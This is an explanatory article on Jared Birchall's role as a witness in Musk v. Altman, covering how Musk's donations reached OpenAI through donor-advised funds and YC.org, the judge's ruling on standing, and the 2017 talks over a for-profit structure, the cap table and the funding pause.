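# Jared Birchall's deposition and e-mails as evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

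## Who is Jared Birchall, and what evidence did he give?

Jared Birchall is an American business executive and former banker who has managed Elon Musk's money since 2016. He runs Excession LLC, Musk's family office, a private firm that handles Musk's finances and affairs. In 2025 and 2026 he was a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, of betraying the nonprofit he had helped found and fund. Birchall was not a party to the suit, but his evidence mattered because Musk's gifts, and much of the paperwork around them, passed through his office.

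### The lawsuit and how it ended

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it roughly $38 million, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, treated as undisputed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved its employees and nearly all the intellectual property it had developed so far. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, the first part of what became a much larger stake.

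Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then brought the federal case on 5 August 2024. He argued that the founders had taken charitable money for one purpose and used what it built for another. On his first day on the stand, he told the jurors that the matter was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI maintained throughout that the suit was sour grapes.

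Far fewer claims reached trial than Musk had filed. AI Law Wiki counts 26 claims in the original complaint, and its page *Musk v Altman et al* lists two as tried: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose that the recipient is legally bound to serve. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk dropped the last of his fraud claims on 24 and 25 April 2026, days before the trial opened.

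Before that, OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to avoid a trial by asking for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim early when no material fact is in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request outright. She granted Microsoft's in part, leaving only the claim that it had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), she ruled on 15 January 2026, and Musk's lawyers filed their damages request the next day. They wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion.

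Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. On 18 May the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict the same day and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

Because the verdict was that Musk had sued too late, it did not decide whether the defendants did what he accused them of, or whether his gifts had created a charitable trust at all. Birchall's knowledge of the payments bore most directly on the trust question. An aide's files can also matter in a dispute about timing, which depends on what the plaintiff knew and when. In her January order the judge had noted that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans", though she did not name them in that passage.

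### Birchall's job

Birchall started at Goldman Sachs in 1999, moved to Merrill the next year and worked in private banking at Morgan Stanley from 2010 to 2016. Musk was a client there, and Birchall helped arrange bank loans totaling nine figures for him when Musk was short of cash. In 2016 Musk hired him away to set up Excession. Musk's donations to OpenAI ran from 2016 to 2020, during Birchall's tenure, so he is close to an ideal witness on how the money moved. He is a much weaker witness on what the founders promised each other at the start, because they had agreed on OpenAI's purpose and form by December 2015, before he took the job.

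Birchall, a money manager, holds papers that Musk and Altman do not because such papers go to the person who carries out a donor's decisions. A rich donor can decide on a gift in one sentence, but somebody else then has to instruct the fund that holds the money, deal with the recipient's questions and keep the records for the tax return. If the gift is paid as rent, as a good part of Musk's was, somebody has to make sure the landlord gets the money. When the principals argue about who will control a proposed company, the draft papers go to the person who would have to arrange the money. Over several years this leaves a file that is often more complete, and better dated, than anyone's memory. However, the file is about how decisions were carried out, so a transfer record can show that $5 million went out in a given quarter but not what either side understood the money to be for.

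Accounts of Birchall's titles at Musk's companies differ. When Musk founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, in 2016, its corporate filings listed Birchall as chief executive, chief financial officer and president, so accounts that give him different titles there don't really contradict each other. He seems to have done little work in these roles. Later press accounts described them as a legal convenience and reported that he took no part in running the company day to day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tweet on Pausing Twitter Deal Was Frustration, Adviser Says* still called him Neuralink's chief executive ten years after its founding.

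Birchall also became a director and executive of The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm, in 2018, and he sits on the board of the Musk Foundation. In 2022 he dealt with the banks that lent money for Musk's purchase of Twitter. In 2023 he incorporated xAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI, and became its secretary and for a time its chief financial officer. xAI hired Mike Liberatore as chief financial officer in 2025, but he left within months. Birchall reportedly remained involved in the company's financial decisions, including raising new funds. His role at xAI is the most relevant to the lawsuit because xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets in February 2025.

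Birchall is not a neutral witness. His livelihood depends on Musk, and in a court deposition years before the OpenAI case he spoke of an "instinct to protect Musk". That is a reason to give the documents more weight than his recollections where they cover the same ground, and to take note when his answers are unfavourable to Musk.

### The deposition of September 2025

A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, normally in a conference room with no judge present. A court reporter records every word, and the lawyers later cite the transcript by page and line. Federal rules ordinarily allow one day of seven hours per witness, so each side wants the relevant documents beforehand. If a lawyer gets a crucial text message a week late, there may not be a second chance to ask the witness about it.

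OpenAI had subpoenaed Birchall and Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who had sat on OpenAI's board. At the start of September 2025, OpenAI told the court that neither had complied and complained of "their repeated failure to honor commitments", according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025). Birchall and Zilis conceded delays in the first collection of his texts and her Gmail messages, but said the work was progressing and the depositions could be rescheduled if necessary.

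The Particle news summary *Altman Asks Judge to Force 72-Hour Turnover of Musk Aides' Messages* reports that Altman's side wanted the key texts and e-mails within 72 hours or, failing that, an extra, preliminary deposition of each witness before the scheduled one. Musk's lawyers replied that both witnesses had already handed over large quantities of messages, and they opposed deposing anyone twice. Both sides called the two aides central witnesses and expected to question them later that month. The magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, had not yet ruled and asked for a progress report by that Friday.

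On 22 September a judge ruled largely in OpenAI's favour, finding that Musk had been unreasonably slow to produce his texts with Zilis and Birchall. The judge ordered the three of them to search every message they had exchanged. Swift (2025), in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*, called this a rare step. Normally the parties agree on a list of search terms and look only at the messages that contain them. That method can miss relevant messages between close colleagues, because people who talk every day seldom spell out what they are talking about. Musk's deposition was due that week.

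Birchall was deposed in the same month, and the dispute affects how his testimony should be read. A witness who says he does not remember something is hard to challenge without the message that would remind him. How far OpenAI's lawyers could test Birchall's memory depended on how many of the relevant messages they had received by the day of his deposition.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from another deposition in the same suit, lists MoloLamken as counsel for Musk, Dechert for Microsoft, Cooley for Sutskever, and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz for OpenAI. This suggests which firms may have attended Birchall's deposition, but it doesn't establish who questioned or defended him.

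The firmest evidence of what the deposition covered is a citation in the January order. In her account of the donations, Gonzalez Rogers cites Birchall's transcript from page 172, line 10 to page 174, line 24, a passage on the donor-advised funds through which some of Musk's money passed. That passage fills fewer than three pages of a transcript that has at least 174. The February 2025 bid seems to have received little attention in the deposition. Reece (2026) quotes The Verge's reporters, who had the impression when the bid came up at trial that Musk's lawyers had not given OpenAI proper discovery on it at the deposition stage.

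### How parts of it became public

A deposition transcript stays private, in the lawyers' hands, until one of them needs it, usually to support or oppose a motion. That lawyer then files only the pages that help, as an exhibit. If a party has marked the contents confidential, the lawyer may file the exhibit under seal, which lets the judge read it without making it public.

Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that thousands of pages of sealed material became public in early January 2026, around the summary judgment hearing, including partial depositions of most of the main figures. Heath named seven of these witnesses, including Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but not Birchall. The press was more interested in other material, above all the private diary in which Brockman had written about the nonprofit's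 future and his own finances. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, judged the diary likely to be a major problem for the defendants.

The excerpt from Birchall's deposition is Exhibit 14 to a declaration by Walter H. Hawes, number 351-3 on the court's docket. Musk's side appears to have filed the declaration in answer to OpenAI's motion, because it also includes the diary entries and has a later docket number than the motion, which is number 327. If so, Musk's lawyers chose the excerpt because they thought those pages would help him.

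At summary judgment, a court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion and leave questions of credibility for trial, so the judge's use of the passage does not mean she found Birchall believable. Heath quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying in court that part of the case was "about whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reported that a magistrate judge overseeing copyright suits against OpenAI has ordered the company to hand over deposition transcripts from the Musk litigation. The order gives more lawyers access to the full transcripts but does not make them public.

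### Testimony in other cases

Birchall has testified often enough that his appearances are easy to mix up. His deposition in this case is not the one reported as unsealed in July 2024, because Musk did not file the federal suit until that August. In March 2026, some weeks before he testified to the Oakland jury, Birchall also testified in the trial that Twitter's former investors brought against Musk over a tweet putting his purchase of the company on hold. He said Musk tweeted out of frustration because he had asked several times for data on automated accounts and "he hadn't gotten it", according to Bloomberg Law. Musk lost that trial and has appealed two of its orders to the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reported.

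In *Musk v. Altman* itself, Birchall's evidence takes three forms:

- Documents, from 2016 onwards: e-mails and financial papers that passed through his office, including a September 2017 cap table, which set out who would own what share of a proposed for-profit OpenAI. Trial exhibits of this sort came out piece by piece, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gathered them as they appeared.
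- Deposition, September 2025: sworn answers to the lawyers' questions, including the passage on donor-advised funds that the judge cited in January 2026.
- Live testimony, 30 April 2026: Birchall took the stand directly after Musk. The following week the judge struck what he had said about the funding of the 2025 bid, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom, so that it no longer counted as evidence.

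## How did Musk's money reach OpenAI, and why did the route matter?

All of Musk's cash went first to another charity, which took ownership of it and then made its own grant to OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had therefore lost the right to sue over how OpenAI used the money. Birchall's office had arranged the transfers, so the judge used his deposition when she ruled on the argument.

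### How much Musk gave

According to the January order that FindLaw reproduces, Musk's roughly $38 million included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Gonzalez Rogers did not list each payment, but most can be reconstructed from the trial exhibits that The Verge catalogued. Many early payments went to YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts on OpenAI's behalf.

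| When | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Gift to YC.org | $0.5 million |
| Mid-2016 | Grant to YC.org for OpenAI | $5 million |
| August 2016 | Grant for OpenAI | $4.5 million |
| Late 2016 | Inferred from Birchall's total for the year | about $5 million |
| Early 2017 | Gift through YC.org (letter of March 2017) | $5 million |
| Spring 2017 | Gift through YC.org (letter of June 2017) | $5 million |
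| September 2016 to September 2020 | Office rent | $12.7 million |
| | Total | about $37.7 million |

The late-2016 payment is inferred from Musk's total for the year. In August 2017 Birchall confirmed to Zilis that Musk had given $15.4 million in 2016. The first three gifts in the table come to $10 million. The remaining $5.4 million is roughly one more quarterly payment plus three months' rent at the starting rate of about $142,000 a month. This fits with e-mails from October and November 2016, in which Birchall arranged to move shares from the Musk Foundation to finance OpenAI.

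Birchall's figure for 2017, $16 million, is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Added to the 2016 total and the rent Musk paid after leaving the board, it would bring Musk's giving to more than $41 million. By August 2017, Musk seems to have made only two quarterly payments and paid some rent, perhaps $11 million or $12 million in all. That is close to $5 million less than Birchall's figure, and the difference is about the size of the next quarterly payment, which Birchall held back that August and never sent. He may have counted it as paid.

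The rent also went up. Grant records show $175,000 a month in 2017, but Musk paid just under $10 million after February 2018, or an average of more than $300,000 a month.

Musk's $38 million was less than he had agreed to give and less than he later said he had given. In February 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, but on the reconstruction above he paid five of the twelve instalments. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million. OpenAI said in its counterclaims of April 2025 that he had pledged $1 billion, though its founding announcement said only that its donors had together committed that sum. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, pressed Musk on whether he had backed off his commitment, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described Musk as visibly irritated by the questions.

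Still, Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. In its October motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) reported about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, so Musk's share was a little under 30 percent. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when the nonprofit started, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### The path of one payment

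American donors can deduct a gift from their taxable income if the recipient is a recognised charity, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. OpenAI did not yet have that status in early 2016. YC.org, a nonprofit tied to Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman then ran, agreed to be its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives gifts for a project that is not yet tax-exempt.

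Musk also used donor-advised funds (DAFs). A DAF is a charitable account whose sponsor, here Vanguard or Fidelity, owns the money while the donor keeps only the right to advise where it goes. Donors like these accounts because they can take the tax deduction in one year and choose the charities later.

The $5 million grant of mid-2016 appears to have gone through both kinds of intermediary:

1. Money went into Musk Charitable, an account that Musk had opened at Vanguard's charitable arm in July 2014. Vanguard owned it from then on, and Musk could not take it back. For money that Musk put in himself, the tax deduction arose at this step, whether or not any charity had yet received a dollar.
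2. Musk's side advised Vanguard to send $5 million to YC.org for the "OpenAI Artificial Intelligence Research Program". Vanguard had no legal duty to follow the advice.
3. Vanguard made the grant, and YC.org became the owner. Under tax rules a fiscal sponsor also has to keep control and discretion over the funds, so YC.org was not supposed to be a mere conduit. This step brought Musk no second deduction.
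4. YC.org passed the money to OpenAI, which could then spend it.

When Musk gave directly to YC.org, he could deduct that gift. Once OpenAI had its own tax exemption, Vanguard or Fidelity could pay it directly, without going through YC.org. For money from the Musk Foundation, the deduction would normally have come earlier, when the donor gave to the foundation. The transfer mattered to the foundation for another reason, because, as OpenAI pointed out, private foundations must distribute a minimum amount to charity every year.

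Gonzalez Rogers described the money as going first through YC.org and later through donor-advised funds (DAFs), but the exhibits suggest that the two routes overlapped. DAF money was already reaching YC.org in 2016, and YC.org was still acknowledging $5 million gifts in June 2017, the month of the application for the Fidelity account. Most of the quarterly money therefore seems to have passed through YC.org, while the later route carried mainly rent.

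At least once, Musk lost track of how his money was reaching OpenAI. In July 2016 Birchall told him that the first quarterly contribution had not gone out because OpenAI had no entity able to receive it. "My credibility is at stake here," Musk wrote, asking whether he had sent OpenAI nothing at all. He answered "Good" when Birchall explained that the funds had since gone through a temporary charity.

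Some of the people at YC.org were also at OpenAI. Chris Clark, who signed YC.org's letters to Musk as its treasurer, was OpenAI's chief operating officer at one time. Even so, YC.org may have been more than an intermediary on paper. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 listed around $13 million of revenue, less than the $15.4 million that Birchall counted from Musk alone, possibly because YC.org still held part of the money at the end of the year or had spent it on OpenAI's behalf.

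### OpenAI's argument that Musk had no standing

Article III of the US Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to have standing, which means showing an injury to a legally protected interest of their own. OpenAI argued that Musk had no such interest left because he "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI"; the donations came from Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which by then owned the money.

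The main precedent was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had put money into a donor-advised fund (DAF) at Schwab and sued over fees he considered excessive. He lost for lack of standing because, in the trial court's words, he "gave up title to and control of his donation" in return for an immediate tax deduction.

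OpenAI argued that Musk's case was even weaker than Pinkert's. Pinkert had sued the organisation he gave to, whereas Musk was suing a charity that had received the money through intermediaries, and according to the motion no court had allowed a DAF donor to do that. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk was not the settlor, the person who creates a trust by putting property into it. If anyone had created a trust for OpenAI, they said, it was the three intermediaries.

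OpenAI also argued that the route made no difference. On its reading of California law, even a direct donor cannot enforce a charitable gift unless he has kept a right to get the property back, and Musk had disclaimed any such right. Otherwise, enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the state attorney general. Musk had already applied for permission to sue in the attorney general's place and been refused.

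This argument is serious because the law gives the deduction early on the basis that the donor has given up the money, and it seems odd for him to say years later that he kept some claim to it. The difficulty is that the argument would leave a charity free to ignore the terms of any gift paid through an intermediary, unless the intermediary or a public official chose to act.

### Why the judge rejected it

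Gonzalez Rogers had held earlier in the case that the settlor of a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, and she kept to that view in January 2026. She relied on the Third Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that California courts often follow, and on *L.B. Research*, a 2005 California case. In that case, a donor had funded a professorship at UCLA's medical school on stated conditions, and the court let the donor sue when UCLA did not meet them.

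She then explained why she thought OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert had complained about fees, on which he had never reserved a right to advise. Musk was challenging what the final recipient did with the money, and he relied on a right he had kept and used, to advise the sponsor to give to OpenAI. She added that the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B. Research* because the UCLA donor had made a restricted gift and Pinkert had not.

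She cited the passage about DAFs in Birchall's deposition on two points. In her account of the facts, she used it to support the statement that no party had identified a case where a DAF or YC.org failed to pass on Musk's money when directed. In her legal analysis, she cited it with another exhibit for the finding that Musk advised the gifts and the sponsoring organisations carried them out. She thought this made it particularly clear that Musk still had standing despite giving through an intermediary. She wrote that a contrary ruling would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

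Birchall was well placed to testify about this, and nobody seems to have contradicted him. But his evidence concerns what the sponsors did, which doesn't settle OpenAI's point that they were free to refuse Musk's advice. Vanguard could have followed it sixty times out of sixty and still had the right to refuse. The evidence helped because Gonzalez Rogers treated the advisory right as legally valuable, and Musk had exercised it. In *Pinkert* the Ninth Circuit had left open whether such a right is a property right, a contractual right "or something else".

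Her comparison with *L.B. Research* also assumes that Musk's gifts were restricted, which OpenAI denied. If they were unrestricted, Musk's position seems much closer to Pinkert's. Musk's agreements with the sponsors described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable, and OpenAI argued that he therefore had no power to bind the sponsors' later grants. Gonzalez Rogers did not explain how a condition set by Musk could survive that first, unconditional transfer. She found a genuine factual dispute about whether he had attached terms to his gifts and left it for trial.

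### What the jury heard from Birchall

On 30 April 2026 Musk's lawyer Robert Kry questioned Birchall about the gifts. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* describes extensive questions about Musk's contributions and some Teslas. The jurors saw a summary of about 60 donations. In the live coverage that includes Lawler (2026), *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, Adi Robertson reported Birchall's testimony that Musk had directed the donations and that he had helped carry out every one. The number is plausible, because monthly rent from September 2016 to September 2020 makes 49 payments and the larger gifts account for several more. Lopatto's impression was that Musk's side had called Birchall mainly to get financial documents into the record.

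Later that day Birchall answered questions about tax deductions for charitable giving. Savitt had also asked Musk about his deductions, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. The judge had already ruled that Musk did not lose standing by taking a deduction, but the subject could still help OpenAI by reminding jurors that Musk had benefited from giving the money.

The one reported conflict between Musk's testimony and the paperwork concerned four Teslas that went to OpenAI staff. When Gonzalez Rogers asked about them earlier in the day, Musk said he had bought the cars at full price and given them to the individuals personally, not to OpenAI. The stipulated facts, which both sides had agreed on before trial, described the cars as a contribution in kind to OpenAI. Kry's questioning then brought up a confirmation that Clark had sent Musk in January 2018, acknowledging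 a gift of four Tesla sedans worth around $250,000 in total.

Some evidence supports Musk's version. In July 2017 he offered cars to founding members of the team in appreciation of their work, and Birchall said he would follow up with the details. OpenAI agreed that Musk had named four employees and that those four received the cars as bonuses. So Musk seems to have intended the cars as presents for the four employees but formally given them to OpenAI. The formal recipient matters for tax, because a donor can deduct a gift to a charity but not one to an individual.

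The discrepancy also matters for the lawsuit because the cars were Musk's best example of property given directly to OpenAI, and he weakened that example by saying he gave them to individuals. The cars also came with a clear instruction about who should have them, which OpenAI followed. Lopatto, writing on the same live page as Lawler, was unsure whether the discrepancy mattered, which is fair for a quarter of a million dollars out of $38 million. But it does show that Birchall's files were a better guide to the form of a gift than Musk's memory.

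### Did the gifts come with conditions?

Musk's win on standing did not prove that a trust existed. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) explains that a nonprofit can normally spend donations on its mission as it likes, but a gift for a specific use creates a charitable trust. In the Restatement's example, money given to an institution creates a trust if it is given to support medical research, but not if it is given for the institution's general purposes. Musk said he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit.

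OpenAI replied that these were its own public commitments, which applied to every donor's money. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. At trial, Musk told Savitt that no lawyer had set terms and conditions for his donations. He also acknowledged that there was no contract. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter.

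Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, in her closing argument, mocked the idea that Musk's gifts had strings "strong enough to last forever" and told jurors that no testimony or other evidence had shown restrictions on them. That testimony included Birchall's, and he had helped to carry out every gift.

Birchall's silence says very little about what the founders told each other in 2015, before his time. It counts for more on the transfers, because a donor who wants to restrict a gift would normally say so in the grant instructions or a covering letter, and those went through Birchall's office. Musk also knew that terms mattered. When Altman was negotiating a donation of computing power from Microsoft in August 2016, Musk wrote that "Gifts are only as good as the T&C" and asked to see the exact conditions.

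The mid-2016 grant gives some support for a trust because its stated purpose was OpenAI's AI research programme, which is similar to the medical research in the Restatement. But the records describe the monthly payments from 2017 to 2020 as "general support", wording that weighs against a trust. The Verge's descriptions of these records mention no requirement that OpenAI stay a nonprofit or publish its work.

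Musk argues that he did not need to put his conditions in writing because OpenAI's founding documents already contained them. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the legal part of this argument. She held that a donor need not add a condition that goes beyond the charity's mission, since a gift to a research hospital for research can create a trust even though the hospital does research anyway. There is also some evidence for the factual part. In October 2015, before giving anything, Musk told Altman that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The original certificate of incorporation stated that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain, but it committed OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

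OpenAI had the stronger argument about the gift paperwork, but Musk had a legal theory under which the paperwork was not decisive. The jury did not have to decide between them because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Musk came closest to setting an express written condition in September 2017, when he e-mailed the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. All of the $5 million payments had gone out by then, so any condition the e-mail set could cover only the rent he paid afterwards. According to KTVU, Eddy argued that any trust had ended with the last rent payment in September 2020.

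## What do the documents show about the 2017–18 talks on OpenAI's structure?

By September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, he and the other founders had spent about two months discussing a for-profit company that would replace the nonprofit or operate alongside it. They negotiated mostly among themselves, with Zilis carrying messages. Birchall appears in the public documents when there was a payment to hold back, a company to register or a table of shares to make readable.

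| Date | Document | Sender and recipients | Exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | E-mails on China, a for-profit and the gift of Teslas | Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Birchall | 93 |
| August 2017 | Exchange about filing for a for-profit | Zilis and Birchall | 646 |
| August 2017 | Exchange about the held payment | Birchall and Musk | 662 |
| During the talks | E-mail giving the reason for the pause | Birchall | — |
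| September 2017 | Cap table | Birchall to Musk | 153 |
| 15 September 2017 | Certificate of incorporation | State filing | 693 |
| 31 August 2018 | Forwarded term sheet and reply | Zilis and Birchall | 828 |

### How the talks began

By mid-2017 the founders thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, would cost billions of dollars to build. Brockman met Musk on 13 July and texted Zilis that evening that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI (2024) published the text in a timeline of the dispute. The text is Brockman's summary of what Musk told him, but he wrote it within hours of the meeting and years before anyone sued.

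A week later Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans and called it "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman proposed a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018. Musk did not object and replied that he had a "tentative game plan". Birchall was on a version of this chain, but The Verge describes only one contribution from him, an offer to follow up about the Teslas.

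In August Zilis and Birchall discussed filing for a for-profit branch. "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely," she wrote, and she listed who would run it among the unknowns. The exchange shows that Birchall knew of the plan by then. It is weaker evidence of Musk's motive, because Birchall was learning about that from Zilis. Either side can use her phrase, since a founder might want control to keep a company on its mission or to keep it for himself.

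### The funding pause

Musk made his last $5 million quarterly gift in May 2017, according to a deposition passage that came up in his cross-examination (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In August, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the next one and asked whether to keep holding, and Musk told him to continue. This exchange is the best evidence of the pause because Musk approved it in writing, but as described it doesn't include a reason.

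Birchall explained the withheld payment in an e-mail that came up during his cross-examination on 30 April 2026 and that Lopatto (2026) quoted in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. He wrote that he had the payment ready when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever he was suspending the funding until they agreed on "the right path moving forward". Birchall knew first-hand that the payment was ready and was not sent, but he knew what Musk had told the two founders only from someone he did not name.

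The day before, during Musk's testimony, the court had seen an e-mail from Clark about the pause. Lopatto reports its subject but not its wording or date. Clark handled money at both YC.org and OpenAI, so his e-mail is evidence that OpenAI's side learned of the pause. It doesn't establish when they learned or what reason anyone gave them.

The timing matters because withholding money puts pressure on people only if they know about it. In August messages that the newsletter Briefs reported, Zilis told Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, that OpenAI was "likely to realize this week" that the $5 million was missing. That seems to conflict with Birchall's understanding that Musk had already told Brockman and Sutskever. Musk may have told them between the two messages, or Birchall's informant may have been wrong. Zilis also expected the news to have a "big psychological impact", so at least one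 person close to Musk saw that the missing money could create pressure. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, had covered the gap.

### The cap table and the board

In September Birchall e-mailed Musk a "more user friendly version" of the cap table that he said Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. The remaining 15.77 percent appears to have been for staff, since The Verge describes a reserve for employees and a list of the first employees, by name or nickname, with a proposed amount for each.

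Birchall's wording indicates that the numbers came from Brockman and Sutskever and that he only tidied up the presentation. But the two men were probably responding to a demand from Musk. On 4 September Zilis had told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. In August she had described Brockman as fairly set on an equal split, and he testified that the other founders had proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for whoever put in cash, according to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. In the cap table, only the three founders other than Musk have equal shares.

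The table is evidence of an offer, but nothing public shows that Musk accepted it. When Brockman sent him a cap table that month (Exhibit 679), Musk answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this." It is unclear whether this was the same table. It is also unclear whether Musk objected to the shares or to the amounts the others would invest, which Brockman had raised in the same e-mail.

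Musk set out his terms for the board in an e-mail to Sutskever, copied to Brockman, on 13 September (Exhibit 686). Sutskever had suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others. Musk wanted four of the first seven seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen. At sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

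However, Musk also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and preserved his majority. Lopatto and Robertson reported that Musk at trial called initial control "standard practice" and said he would have had to give it up as investors joined and insisted on seats. His e-mail supports his account of what he intended, but the voting rule would have let him keep control if he changed his mind. Birchall does not appear in this exchange.

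### The company registered in September 2017

OpenAI's timeline states that Musk directed Birchall to create Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., registered on 15 September 2017. It was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The founders called this a "B-corp". OpenAI repeated the account in its April 2025 counterclaims and described the registration as Musk "implementing his plan".

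The certificate proves that the company existed and when it began, but does not by itself prove who ordered its formation. The direct source for Birchall's part is OpenAI, a party to the suit. OpenAI's account does fit Birchall's August exchange with Zilis about a filing, and a September text (Exhibit 691) in which Musk told Zilis and others to get going on the OpenAI B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". That text is awkward for both sides because it shows Musk setting up the for-profit himself, but in the belief that he was keeping a promise to two of the people who now say the plan was his.

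Notes of a September call show that Musk wanted OpenAI to have a charitable purpose but was not asking for it to remain only a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her January order that Musk had insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The day after her ruling, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer extract from the notes containing that phrase. In it, Musk asks how to move "from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. He adds that the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

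### "Discussions are over"

The talks collapsed five days after the registration. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman (Exhibit 158). They objected that the structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and questioned why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much. Musk replied nine minutes later that "discussions are over" (Exhibit 157). He told them either to leave or to continue with the nonprofit, and said he would not fund OpenAI until they had firmly committed to stay.

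By then Musk's office had been withholding the quarterly payment for weeks, so his e-mail extended the freeze but changed the condition for ending it. Under the condition in Birchall's e-mail, the money would resume when the founders agreed on a path, which could still be a for-profit. Musk now wanted them to stay with the nonprofit. He added in a second message that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", because those terms were no longer on offer. Of the documents, that follow-up is the strongest evidence against the idea that he was still using money to get his for-profit.

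Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Zilis that he too would like to continue with it. Musk relies on these written reassurances, among others, though neither man promised that OpenAI would never add a for-profit.

What Musk wanted next is in dispute. According to OpenAI's account, published during the lawsuit, Zilis reported in early October that Musk would accept a commitment to the nonprofit if he got two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. She also said that a B-corp might still be possible, but not for six to nine months. If that account is accurate, Musk had postponed the for-profit rather than rejected it.

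Brockman's notes of 6 November are better evidence for Musk. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest with him. OpenAI replies that the two men never accepted Musk's terms, because they did not want to deceive him. This is a fair reading of the first remark but explains the second less well.

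### Tesla, the resignation and the term sheet

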